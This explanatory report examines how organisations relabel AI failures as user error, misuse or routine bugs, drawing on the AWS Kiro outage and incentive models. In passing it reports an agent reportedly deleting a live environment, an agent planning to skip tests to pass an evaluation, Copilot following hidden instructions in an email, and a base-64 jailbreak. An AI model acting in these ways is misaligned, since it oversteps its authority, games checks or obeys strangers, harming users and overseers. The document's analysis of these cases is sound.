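# Strategic relabeling of failures and the reliability of AI incident reporting

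## What is relabeling, and how does it differ from a fair finding of user error?

AI incident reporting means recording AI system failures and passing the records to people who can act on them or learn from them, such as regulators, industry bodies and the keepers of public databases. Aviation, health care and heavy industry have reported incidents this way for decades, but the practice is still new for AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that drafts common definitions for policy, still described "AI incident" as an "emerging term".

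The organisation that built or ran the system usually learns of a failure first and must classify it. Relabeling means placing an event in a category that carries a lighter duty or less blame than the evidence supports. It is strategic when the organisation chooses the category for that lighter consequence. Under-reporting differs from relabeling because the organisation fails to record the event or pass it on at all. Relabeling leaves a record whose details may all be accurate, but people looking for AI failures won't find it because it is filed under another category.

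### One outage, several names

In mid-December 2025 some customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows them what they spend on the cloud. Two months later the Financial Times published an explanation from four people familiar with the matter, which Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes. An agent carries out actions itself instead of only suggesting them. Kiro reportedly determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service was down for 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that this was at least the second recent disruption in which Amazon's AI tools played a central role, and a senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

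Amazon replied within a day, in what GeekWire called an unusually pointed public rebuttal. It wrote that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the event had affected a single service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer had enquired about it, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It called the claim of a second event "entirely false". In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, a spokesperson added that the region was one of two in mainland China and that Kiro by default requests authorisation before it takes any action. The company said the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

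The two accounts contradict each other about the second outage, but they conflict much less about the December one than their tone suggests. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted a production environment (a live system that customers use). An engineer may have held too broad a role, and the agent may have used that role to delete something. Both can be true, in which case the dispute is about which fact determines how the incident is labeled.

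| Name for the event | Fact it rests on | What tends to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent failure | Kiro reportedly chose to delete and rebuild the environment | The event counts as an AI incident; developers study how the agent selects its actions; buyers of Kiro have questions |
| Permissions error | The engineer's role allowed more than anyone intended | The team narrows the role and leaves the agent alone |
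| Process failure | No second person had to review access to production | Management adds a review, and some of the blame moves up from the engineer |
| Minor bug | One service, one region, no customer enquiries | An internal review closes the matter and nobody outside hears of it |

Amazon publicly attributed the incident to user error, but it also fixed the process afterwards by making peer review mandatory for production access. There is nothing improper in doing both, and the fix suggests that Amazon's internal understanding of the incident was broader than its public finding.

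Outside incident databases labeled the event differently. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in its automated incident monitor, classifies the event as an AI incident in which a malfunction disrupted critical infrastructure. An AI system wrote the entry, and the OECD says it is not an official view. The classification looks overstated, because it treats cloud computing in general as critical infrastructure, but the service that failed was a spending dashboard in one region. The entry also repeats the claim of at least two outages without mentioning that Amazon denies the second. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), part of a public collection of reported AI failures, presents both the press reports and Amazon's rebuttal, but its machine classification gives "AI" as the main cause. Neither entry is based on the agent's logs.

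### What counts as an AI incident

The OECD, in a definition Sidhu and colleagues quote in full, describes an AI incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm must be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly have led to such harm a hazard. Safety engineers would call many of these events near misses, meaning that they could have caused harm but did not.

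The AI Incident Database defines incidents more broadly than the OECD, as any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is "implicated". An allegation is enough, so a company's denial does not keep an event out. The system need only be implicated, so nobody has to show that it was the main cause. The Kiro case therefore qualifies even if Amazon's account is entirely correct. Under the OECD's definition, one first has to argue about whether a missing dashboard is one of the listed kinds of harm.

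The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers the use of AI systems as well as their malfunction, and indirect as well as direct harm. Harm caused by a person's mistake in operating an AI system can therefore still qualify. Neither definition supports the common inference from "user error" to "not an AI incident". However, two statutes, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, attach their duties to narrower terms.

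Five milder labels recur, including "user error", "misuse" and "routine bug". "User error" attributes the event to an unintended mistake by the person using or configuring the system. "Misuse" attributes it to a use that the provider forbade or did not intend. "Routine bug" puts it in the ordinary queue of software defects, where an agent's bad decision and a typing mistake in a script can look alike.

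An incident labeled a "security matter" goes to a different team, with its own vocabulary and channels. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's workplace assistant 365 Copilot through which an email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to give away confidential data. Researchers reported the flaw, Microsoft fixed it, and it received a number in the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities. This is how security teams are supposed to handle a flaw. But EchoLeak was also a case of an AI agent following a stranger's instructions, and the public advisories leave out the information that would explain why it did.

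The last label is "research finding". During an evaluation, one of OpenAI's agents wrote a plan to cheat by skipping the tests that its code had to pass. The public learned of this from a research paper. Publication is plainly better than silence, but a paper about a class of behaviour is not the same as a dated record of an event. All five labels are correct some of the time, so someone who wants to make a failure sound less serious can use them plausibly.

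### From the event to the public record

If an agent does damage inside a company, several people have to handle the event before anyone outside can read about it, and at each step the event can be labeled in a way that keeps it from being reported further.

Sidhu and colleagues describe layers of automated filters and monitors that detect possible incidents, followed by triage, in which staff separate false alarms from real events and assign a severity. The severity determines the response process, so an event rated low may get a quick repair instead of an investigation. AI developers share no standard severity scale, so one firm may treat as routine what another would treat as an emergency, and no widely adopted system collects near misses. Automated monitors also miss many incidents. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors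 reported 38.3% of the incidents. User complaints to the help desk are therefore a large part of detection, and the help desk's first guess at a category may never be revised.

The next step is attribution, deciding what caused the event. The label "user error" has most of its effect here, because it gives investigators a natural place to stop. Once they have found a person who made a mistake, they may never ask why the mistake was so easy to make. The evidence may also be deleted before anyone looks again. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping full logs of an agent's inputs, outputs and written reasoning, and storing them longer where an investigation needs it. They report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers an arrangement with no storage. The Financial Times published its story about two months after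 the Cost Explorer outage. On a 30-day schedule with no extension, nobody could by then have checked the attribution against the logs.

The organisation then records the event. Amazon says its internal Correction of Error procedure reviews incidents regardless of their effect on customers. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says that AWS had an internal report on the cause of the December interruption and never shared it publicly. Even in an internal record, the category matters, because a later search for agent failures will only return events filed as agent failures.

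The company then discloses the incident if the law requires it or if it chooses to. The final stage is entry in a public database. The two best-known databases take most of their material from the press and some from public submissions. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, judge that such databases catch only a fraction of AI harms. The Kiro case entered the AI Incident Database in April 2026, almost four months after the event, because four people talked to a newspaper. If they had kept quiet, the outage would have stayed in an internal report as a misconfigured role, and outsiders would have had no reason to ask about an agent.

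### When "user error" is a fair finding

People do make mistakes, and an incident system that could not record them would be useless. But a finding of "user error" identifies only who acted last, and investigators usually need to know what conditions made the failure possible.

Human factors, the study of how people and equipment fail together, takes the second approach. It treats an accident as the result of a chain of causes that runs from an organisation's habits, through supervision and working conditions, to the final slip. Ezell and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents and sort the causes into three groups.

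System factors are properties the agent has wherever it is used: its training data, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors belong to the particular setting. They include an ambiguous task, misleading information, and tools that are broken, insecure or too powerful for the job. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in what the agent does, such as overlooking an input, misunderstanding it, choosing a bad course of action or carrying out a good one badly. The term is a way of grouping behaviour and implies nothing about an inner life. The cognitive error is the factor closest to the harm, but system and contextual factors create the conditions for it.

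Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access as a contextual factor, so the misconfigured role that Amazon offered as the alternative to an AI explanation is, in their scheme, a standard part of an AI agent incident. The reported decision to delete the environment would be a cognitive error, specifically one of decision-making. Whatever let the agent proceed without a human check falls under scaffolding or configuration. The causal chain also extends to the organisation. According to Engadget, Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use of Kiro and was tracking adoption closely. All of these causes can be real at once, and each calls for a different fix.

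Blame for a failure often falls only on the person involved. In a 2019 article, Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, called this pattern the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to a failure in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame, despite having had little control over the machinery, and that this protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators were blamed even though they had been working from confusing instruments.

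The Kiro case fits this only in part, because Elish's operators had responsibility without much control, while the AWS engineers had a fair amount of it. Amazon says users configure what Kiro may do, and one of the newspaper's sources said the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without intervention. It is reasonable to call that choice a mistake, but less reasonable to call it the whole cause.

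A workable test of the label consists of three questions.

- Was the mistake foreseeable?
- Could the design have prevented it?
- Would the same act have been harmless with another system?

If the answer to all three questions is no, "user error" is a fair finding. If any answer is yes, the user may still be at fault, but the label is incomplete, and an organisation that stops there has left out a cause it could have fixed.

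For the AWS outage, the answer to the first question is fairly clearly yes. Over-broad access is a familiar hazard, and Ezell and colleagues mention an earlier agent that was given remote command access to a user's machine and altered it until it no longer worked. The answer to the second is also yes, judging by Amazon's own remedy. Peer review for production access was possible before December, but Amazon made it mandatory only afterwards. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the health technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, and that such access needs peer review, "AI or not". This partly helps Amazon, because it means the gap is not specific to AI, but it does not support the finding that a *user* was at fault.

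The third question is the hardest, and Amazon's argument is strongest here, because a role that permits deletion permits it for everybody, whether by script, by hand or by agent. But Amazon claims only that the same issue *could* occur with any tool, not that it is equally likely with every tool. A misconfigured role deletes nothing until someone uses it. A conventional deployment script does what its author wrote, and an engineer fixing a small fault would presumably hesitate before wiping a live environment. If Kiro did what the employees say, the agent's action turned a misconfigured role into an outage, and how readily it takes such actions is a fact about the agent. The logs would show whether a person approved the deletion and what the agent had told that person about it. Until someone outside Amazon sees them, "user error" seems to describe only one of the outage's causes accurately.

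By contrast, "user error" would be a fair label in the following case. An engineer has only the access the job requires. The agent correctly states that it is about to delete the live system and asks for confirmation. The engineer confirms, and a colleague gives the required second approval. Both have misread which system they are looking at, although the screen names it clearly. Typing the command by hand would have had the same result, and a designer would have little to fix.

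The same test applies to "misuse", but misuse and a system failure can occur together. Some models refuse a forbidden request in plain language but comply when the user encodes it in base-64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. The user means harm, so "misuse" accurately describes what the user did. Ezell and colleagues nevertheless class the model's compliance as a failure of understanding, because the system did not recognise the request. Once researchers had published the trick, it was foreseeable, and a model that recognised the encoded request would have refused it. A record with room for only one cause will omit either the misuse or the safeguard failure. "Misuse" is a sufficient label when no reasonable safeguard would have caught the use, for example when someone asks for an ordinary business letter and later uses it in a fraud.

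The test is imperfect because accidents often look foreseeable in hindsight, and almost any accident could have been prevented with enough money or effort. Relying on facts from before the event helps. Foreseeability can be judged from earlier warnings and near misses, and the design can be judged against the safeguards that comparable tools already had. The comparison can be made with the tool people would actually have used instead. Even then, the test depends on evidence that the organisation under suspicion normally holds.

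### Labels that err the other way

People can also overstate AI's role when they name an event. In November 2026 a series of outages hit the United States. Microsoft's email and meeting services failed on Thursday the 12th. On Friday the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide after trouble at 17 of its 22 en route control centres. On Monday JPMorgan Chase's systems were disrupted for hours, and around the same time a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down.

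In a television interview that Monday night, Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, gave a single explanation for the outages: "I believe that it's the SI." "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Mullin's source was a technology contact he would not name. In the same interview, Mullin called the incidents "all individually unrelated", which is hard to reconcile with a common cause.

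The organisations gave different explanations for their failures. Microsoft blamed an undetected software bug from July, together with heavier traffic and reduced server capacity, and said AI agents had nothing to do with it. Chase blamed a software bug in its on-premises systems. The FAA described a flood of data on its telecommunications network. Two weeks later, its contractor L3Harris gave the fullest account of the ground stop, reported in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). Two types of network router were incompatible, and a recent switch of one circuit from copper wire to fibre made the problem worse, until messages overwhelmed the system. As L3Harris describes it, this chain of events did not involve AI.

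There is decent evidence that rushed security fixes caused the recent outages at US banks, and thinner evidence that they caused the NSA's. On 18 November the Washington Sun, citing three people familiar with private talks, reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had blamed rushed fixes when speaking to members of Congress. They said AI models had found large numbers of security flaws, staff had hurried to patch them before attackers with similar models could strike, and the patches had temporarily overwhelmed the systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, cautions that the report is unverified, but adds that Microsoft's monthly update for October fixed about 1,400 flaws, against about 170 a year before, which makes the report believable. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked botched patches to the NSA and bank outages, according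 to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*. On 24 November Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said on the record that recent banking glitches were due to real-time AI cybersecurity patching, as Betz (2026) reports in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*.

Tangermann (2026) retells the Washington Sun's story under the headline *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, though the article concedes that there is nuance in exactly how AI was involved. By the reported account, the AI models worked as intended and found real flaws, and people then installed more changes than their systems could take. This arguably counts as an AI incident under the OECD's wording, since the use of AI led indirectly to a disruption of infrastructure. But someone who reads "AI caused the outages" will look for a misbehaving model, when the fix lies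 in how banks test and stage their updates.

Over-labelling can also serve an organisation's interests. A bank that blames an outage on the pace of AI draws attention away from its own release testing, though nothing public shows that any bank chose its words for that reason. For an organisation that does not sell AI, blaming AI may be less damaging than blaming its own processes.

### Honest disagreement and intent

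Much disagreement over labels is sincere. Forlini found experts who accepted the same facts about the patches but described them differently. Amit Shah, who runs the company InstaLILY AI, called the outages "a failure of implementation". Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considered them a necessary phase, like closing a bridge to repair a crack. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes on the assumption that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. Ezell and colleagues admit that their own distinction between system and context is blurry, and advise analysts to use whichever category best helps them find a fix.

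That advice suggests one way to tell an honest label from a strategic one. An investigator who wants a repair has a reason to keep every plausible cause in the record, while someone who wants lighter consequences has a reason to stop at a convenient one. However, both motives can lead to the same wording, and so can a lawyer's caution, an engineer's sincere belief that permissions were the root cause, or a press office's hurried reply to a hostile article. People within a large company can also disagree about the cause. Some AWS employees evidently thought the agent was central to the December outage, and whoever wrote the public statement may have sincerely thought otherwise.

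In another Amazon case, the evidence suggests relabeling but doesn't prove it. In March 2026 the company's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document prepared for a meeting about the problem. It reported that the first version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone had deleted the reference before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes this report and Amazon's response. The company said that only one incident had involved AI tools, that none had involved AI-written code, and that the cause was an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

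Amazon also wrote that the cause of the one incident involving AI tools was "unrelated to AI", and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. The first claim is difficult to reconcile with the company's own account, in which an agent drew a wrong conclusion from an old page, a person acted on it, and the system failed to contain the damage. By this section's definition, calling the cause "unrelated to AI" is relabeling, at least in the public statement, because the label is less serious than the accompanying evidence supports.

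The deleted reference could be strong evidence of strategic relabeling, or it could be an ordinary correction to a draft. If only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, a sentence describing a pattern of such incidents was wrong and should have been removed. Amazon says the newspaper later corrected some of its own initial claims. To decide between the two explanations, we would need to know who deleted the reference, what that person knew about the other incidents at the time, and whether anyone had mentioned the consequences of leaving it in.

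## Why would an organisation choose the milder label?

Filing an outage as a permissions error instead of an agent failure can affect whom the organisation must notify, how a lawsuit would go and whether an insurer pays. An organisation therefore has reasons to prefer the milder label even if nobody in it intends to deceive.

### What the label changes

Reporting rules apply to particular kinds of event, so the label can determine whether the organisation has to tell anyone outside. A report brings deadlines, a regulator's questions and possibly an investigation. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, list legal liability, regulatory scrutiny, reputational damage and competitive disadvantage as reasons why AI companies may not want to disclose harm. Voluntary reporting offers little to offset these risks. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy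 AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two public incident databases, submitted an incident to each, and found that neither gave reporters any incentive.

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, thinks liability explains much of companies' silence about AI incidents. Anyone who sues under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, has to establish a harm, and a company's own account of how its AI system hurt somebody is useful evidence. The claimant's lawyers may obtain that account through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side hands over relevant documents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) points out that a jury found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction trial in March 2026, with roughly 2,000 more suits pending. Instead of incident reports, many companies collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues",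 such as user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws. These serve some of the same purposes without using the words "harm" or "incident".

Blaming the user can also save the deployer of an AI system a lot of money in court. Suppose a user loses $100,000 and sues the deployer. Under the American rule of comparative negligence, the court deducts the user's own share of the fault, so a user who is 49% at fault recovers $51,000. Some states also deny any recovery once the user's share reaches a cut-off. Where the cut-off is 50%, raising the user's share from 49% to 50% saves the deployer $51,000.

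Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people divide fault in such cases. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four invented cases, including a data loss and a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, and 36% of them gave the AI system some of it. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked again. In 27% to 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of counting, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. The experiment shows that blame taken off an AI system does not automatically shift to the company behind it, but it did not test company statements, so it doesn't show that a "user error" label changes a verdict.

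Insurance can also give a company a reason to choose the milder label. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) maps the AI risks that insurers cover and exclude. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings, has published an exclusion for generative AI. Read narrowly, it removes cover for only three of the threats on the map, but a broad reading of its phrase "arising out of" could remove cover for many more. The insurer W. R. Berkley has a much wider exclusion. A company whose policy contains such an exclusion might be able to claim for a loss caused by a configuration mistake but not for one caused by an AI agent. However, the company's label doesn't bind the insurer, and a company with dedicated AI cover would have the opposite incentive.

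Worry about liability also affects how companies investigate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that insurers and policyholders sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers after a loss, and that they suppress forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The evidence comes from cyber insurance, but according to the report, there is no reason to expect AI to be an exception.

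Customers may find "user error" believable. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held the human more responsible when the human had set both the goal and the means, and the AI more responsible when it chose the means. A company that describes its agent as just another tool therefore makes its user look more at fault. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) often blamed the person in a scenario without a company suggesting it, and the more experienced users frequently pointed to poor prompts.

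*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models the remaining incentives, which concern investors and staff. More favourable news about a firm raises its share price, an effect that economists have also studied through cyberattacks that companies withheld. An employer who cannot observe effort directly pays a larger bonus when the evidence of effort looks better. The employee in Milgrom's model cannot alter that evidence, but a team that classifies its own failures can. If the team's bonus depends on the number of severe incidents, it has a personal reason to call a borderline one moderate. At Amazon, where leadership was tracking adoption of Kiro, a manager with an adoption target might not have wanted an agent failure on file.

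### Why a wrong label is safer than silence

These reasons would also favour saying nothing, but silence is risky when there is a duty to report, because the law often punishes it separately. Under the American law on hazardous substances, failing to report a release can bring a fine or imprisonment on top of any penalty for the release itself. Hit-and-run laws generally make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident.

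Staying silent about an outage is also hard. Customers notice it, engineers need a ticket before they can repair it, and staff discuss it in messages they cannot all delete. With a milder label, the organisation can explain these traces. Someone who later finds the outage will see a dated record with a cause and a remedy, and may well not investigate further.

If an investigator questions the milder label, the organisation can still point out in its defence that it recorded the event accurately and chose the category early, when it knew little. The investigator would have to prove both that the label was wrong and that the organisation knew this at the time. If the organisation had not recorded the event at all, it would have to explain why.

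### A simple cost model

The choice can be put into a small calculation. An accurate label costs the organisation L, and a milder one costs l. Somebody discovers the mislabel with probability q, in which case the organisation pays L after all, plus a penalty P. The expected cost of the milder label is (1 − q) × l + q × (L + P). Relabeling pays when this is less than L, which works out as:

q < (L − l) / (L − l + P)

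The figures below are invented, and only their proportions matter.

| Case | Accurate label | Milder label | Discovered mislabel | Relabeling pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial penalty (P = 20) | 10 | 1 | 30 | 31% |
| Small penalty (P = 2) | 10 | 1 | 12 | 82% |
| Cheaper accurate report | 4 | 1 | 30 | 10% |

With a small penalty, relabeling would be cheaper even if outsiders discovered four mislabels out of five. In the third case, the regulator lowers the cost of an honest report but leaves the cost of a discovered mislabel at 30, which reduces the threshold from 31% to 10%. To get the same threshold by increasing the penalty alone, the regulator would have to raise P from 20 to 78.

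The same calculation can include not reporting the event at all. Suppose silence costs nothing unless somebody discovers it, and then costs 70 because concealment brings a heavier penalty. With the other figures as in the first row, silence is the cheapest option only if the chance of discovery is below about 2%. Between 2% and 31% the milder label is cheapest, and above 31% the accurate one is. So an organisation may still benefit from using the milder label when the risk of discovery is too high for it to stay silent.

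The model treats the organisation as one person, but the manager who picks the label may lose a bonus this quarter and may have changed jobs before anyone discovers the mistake. It also assumes that the organisation knows which label is accurate, when early evidence is often poor and a company that fears a penalty for honest mistakes may report too much. It keeps q fixed, although a third or fourth mislabel gives investigators a pattern to notice. Finally, it omits the harm of leaving the real cause unrepaired and the possibility that some people would refuse to sign a false record whatever the incentive.

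### The theory of self-reporting

The threshold is a special case of a result in Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In their model of a single harmful act, an authority examines people with probability p and fines those who committed the act an amount s. Anyone who reports themselves pays a smaller amount, r, and is not examined. People will report themselves if r is no greater than p × s. If the authority catches 30% of offenders and fines them 100, an offender who stays silent expects to pay 30, so offenders will report themselves if the charge for doing so is 30 or less. A charge of exactly 30 leaves the incentive to avoid the harm unchanged, and the authority saves the cost of examining everyone who has confessed.

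Their second model is closer to the problem of labels because it has several acts of different severity and lets people report a milder act than the one they committed. To prevent this, the authority must examine each kind of report with a probability equal to the saving from the milder report divided by the extra cost of being caught. This is the same fraction as above.

The authority should therefore check the mildest reports most often. With the figures from the first row of the table, it would need to examine 31% of the reports that cost 1, 20% of those that cost 5, and none of those that cost the full 10. In this model, nobody gains by exaggerating a failure, so the most serious reports need no check for honesty. Regulators still have good reason to study serious reports, which describe the most harm, but a regulator that studies only those will miss the relabeled events.

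The number of reports the authority must examine also depends on how often an examination detects a mislabel. If examinations would miss half of all mislabels because the logs are gone, the authority must examine 62% of the mildest reports instead of 31%. If they would detect fewer than 31% of mislabels, even examining every report would not make honesty cheaper at that penalty.

Kaplow and Shavell offer three explanations for why people do not always report truthfully. The reduction in penalty for reporting may be too small. People may underestimate the risk or not understand what they have done, like a firm that doesn't know that one of its chemicals is regulated. Or people may know that detection is unlikely in their case. The second explanation covers many honest mislabels. The third fits AI companies well, because they usually hold the logs and can judge better than any regulator what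 an investigation would find.

### Why silence does not always count as bad news

According to a more hopeful theory, markets can lead companies to reveal the truth without any examinations. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed the theory independently in 1981, and economists call the process unraveling. Suppose five companies sell AI agents. They had zero, one, two, three and four serious failures last year, and each can prove its own number. Buyers assume that any company that says nothing had the average number, two. The companies with zero and one publish their numbers because they did better than that. Buyers now assume three for the silent companies, so the company with two publishes as well. The company with three then does the same, and everyone can infer that the last silent company had four.

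In Milgrom's version, a salesman may withhold data about a product or describe it vaguely, but may not misreport it. The buyer is extremely sceptical and assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable facts, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. This works only if the buyer can tell that something is missing. The lecture notes *Disclosure models* (2025) list two assumptions behind the result: disclosure costs nothing, and the market knows that the manager always has information.

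The second assumption often fails. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information, and one applies here. If a manager may have nothing to disclose, outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding something. Suppose one company in ten had a serious AI failure this year, and buyers would value a company at 100 if they knew it had no failure and at 60 if they knew it had one. A company without a failure cannot easily prove that nothing happened, so buyers value every silent company at the average, 96. A company that admits its failure drops from 96 to 60, so it has a reason to keep quiet.

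A free choice of category weakens unraveling further, because buyers no longer have the silence that would make them suspicious. A company that announces a "user error" seems to have disclosed what it knew, so buyers who believe the label may value the company at close to 100. Milgrom's salesman cannot mislead buyers this way, since a product demonstration or a truth-in-advertising law would expose a false statement. A category is harder to expose because it is a judgement about facts that may all be true. When Amazon attributed the Cost Explorer outage to misconfigured access controls, for example, the controls may well have been misconfigured.

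Even an honest company might choose a milder label if it expects the accurate one to be misunderstood. Dutta and Trueman (2002) study managers who can credibly disclose facts but not what those facts imply for the firm's value, so they cannot be sure how investors will interpret the disclosure. Similarly, a company may expect headlines about rogue AI if it truthfully reports an agent's part in an outage. Choosing a milder label to avoid this would make its record just as misleading as one written to escape a duty.

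### What favours an accurate label

Most organisations deal with the same regulators, customers and insurers for years. A regulator that discovers one mislabel can examine the organisation's later reports more closely, which adds to the penalty. Suppose the formal penalty is 2, but the regulator also reviews the company's next ten mild reports, and each review costs the company 1. The effective penalty is then 12, and the threshold falls from 82% to 43%. Closer review adds to the penalty only if the regulator keeps track of past mislabels and has the staff to follow them up.

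Employees can raise the chance of discovery with much less effort than inspectors can. The public heard about Kiro's part in the AWS outage because four people talked to a newspaper. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends clear protection for whistleblowers because it can bring out information that developers do not choose to disclose. The threat of exposure is weaker when two or three people settle the category among themselves than when many people know the facts.

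If engineers don't know the true cause of a failure, it may happen again. If a wrong diagnosis leaves a 20% chance of a repeat, and a repeat means a loss of 45, the expected loss is 9. In the model, that cancels the whole gain from relabeling, even if nobody discovers the relabeling. The company therefore has a reason to give its engineers an accurate diagnosis, but it can fix the real cause and still give the public a milder one. Its internal record would then contradict its public statement and could come out in a lawsuit, so its lawyers have a reason to want that record softened too.

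McGregor proposes that in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This would preserve the lessons within the company, but an outsider who later searched for incidents might find only a list of requirements.

McGregor also tells corporate lawyers that their products are broadly getting safer, and that incident reporting is the best way to measure and support that claim. A company with a falling failure rate has evidence to show customers, insurers and courts. But the falling rate is evidence of safety only if the categories stay the same from year to year, since relabeling failures would also lower the reported rate.

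Admitting fault may also preserve trust. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, cites earlier research in which robots that accepted responsibility for an error kept users' trust better than robots that blamed something else. But a robot's apology carries very little risk for its maker, whereas a company's admission of fault can be used against it in court.

### Who takes responsibility after AI harms

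Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the AI Incident Database. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports, from 48 incidents, as responses, a category meant for official public statements by the developer or deployer. Only five fitted that definition. They included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages, and a report by a security company whose robot had hit a 16-month-old boy. None of the five gave enough technical detail for other developers to learn from.

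Many of the other tagged reports recorded reactions from victims, parents or legislators. The rest contained indirect replies, given when journalists or regulators asked, that often blamed a third party or the user. When Sports Illustrated was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under the names of invented authors, its publisher said that another company had supplied the articles and assured it that humans wrote them. After a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for its developer said that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. Both statements may be true, but the second doesn't explain why the model performed so badly without tailoring.

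Richards and colleagues found that responses were less common where the responsible company was easy to identify. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with a response. In these cases, other people were demanding action because they had nobody to hold responsible.

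These figures may not generalise beyond the database, because it relies on press reports, almost all in English, and 48 incidents are a small sample. Richards and colleagues also did not count how often the indirect replies blamed the user or investigate whether the blame was fair. They do report that large technology companies engaged with their responsibility when a regulator had jurisdiction over the harm and applied pressure, but responded superficially or not at all where no regulation covered harm to users.

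## Which events can escape today's AI reporting rules through their label?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 would have required Amazon to report the Cost Explorer outage, whatever the company had called it. Both laws tie reporting to grave harm or a danger of catastrophe, and losing a billing dashboard is neither. Labels start to matter legally once the damage is serious. A company can't easily call a death something else, but it can dispute what caused the death, whether the person was using the system as intended, or whether the system was on the market yet. Any of these disputes can determine whether it has to report.

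### The harms on the EU's list

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". Article 3(49) defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to one of four kinds of harm, so near misses do not count. The four kinds are death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

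The most detailed official reading of these words is *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened for comment in September 2025. A final version was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, but the Commission does not appear to have published one.

The Commission reads "irreversible" and "serious" strictly. Signs that a disruption is irreversible include having to rebuild physical infrastructure, losing essential records permanently, and needing years to replace a substation. If an AI system blacks out a city for a day and nobody is hurt, the provider can correctly call it a temporary outage. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose, and the cost should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

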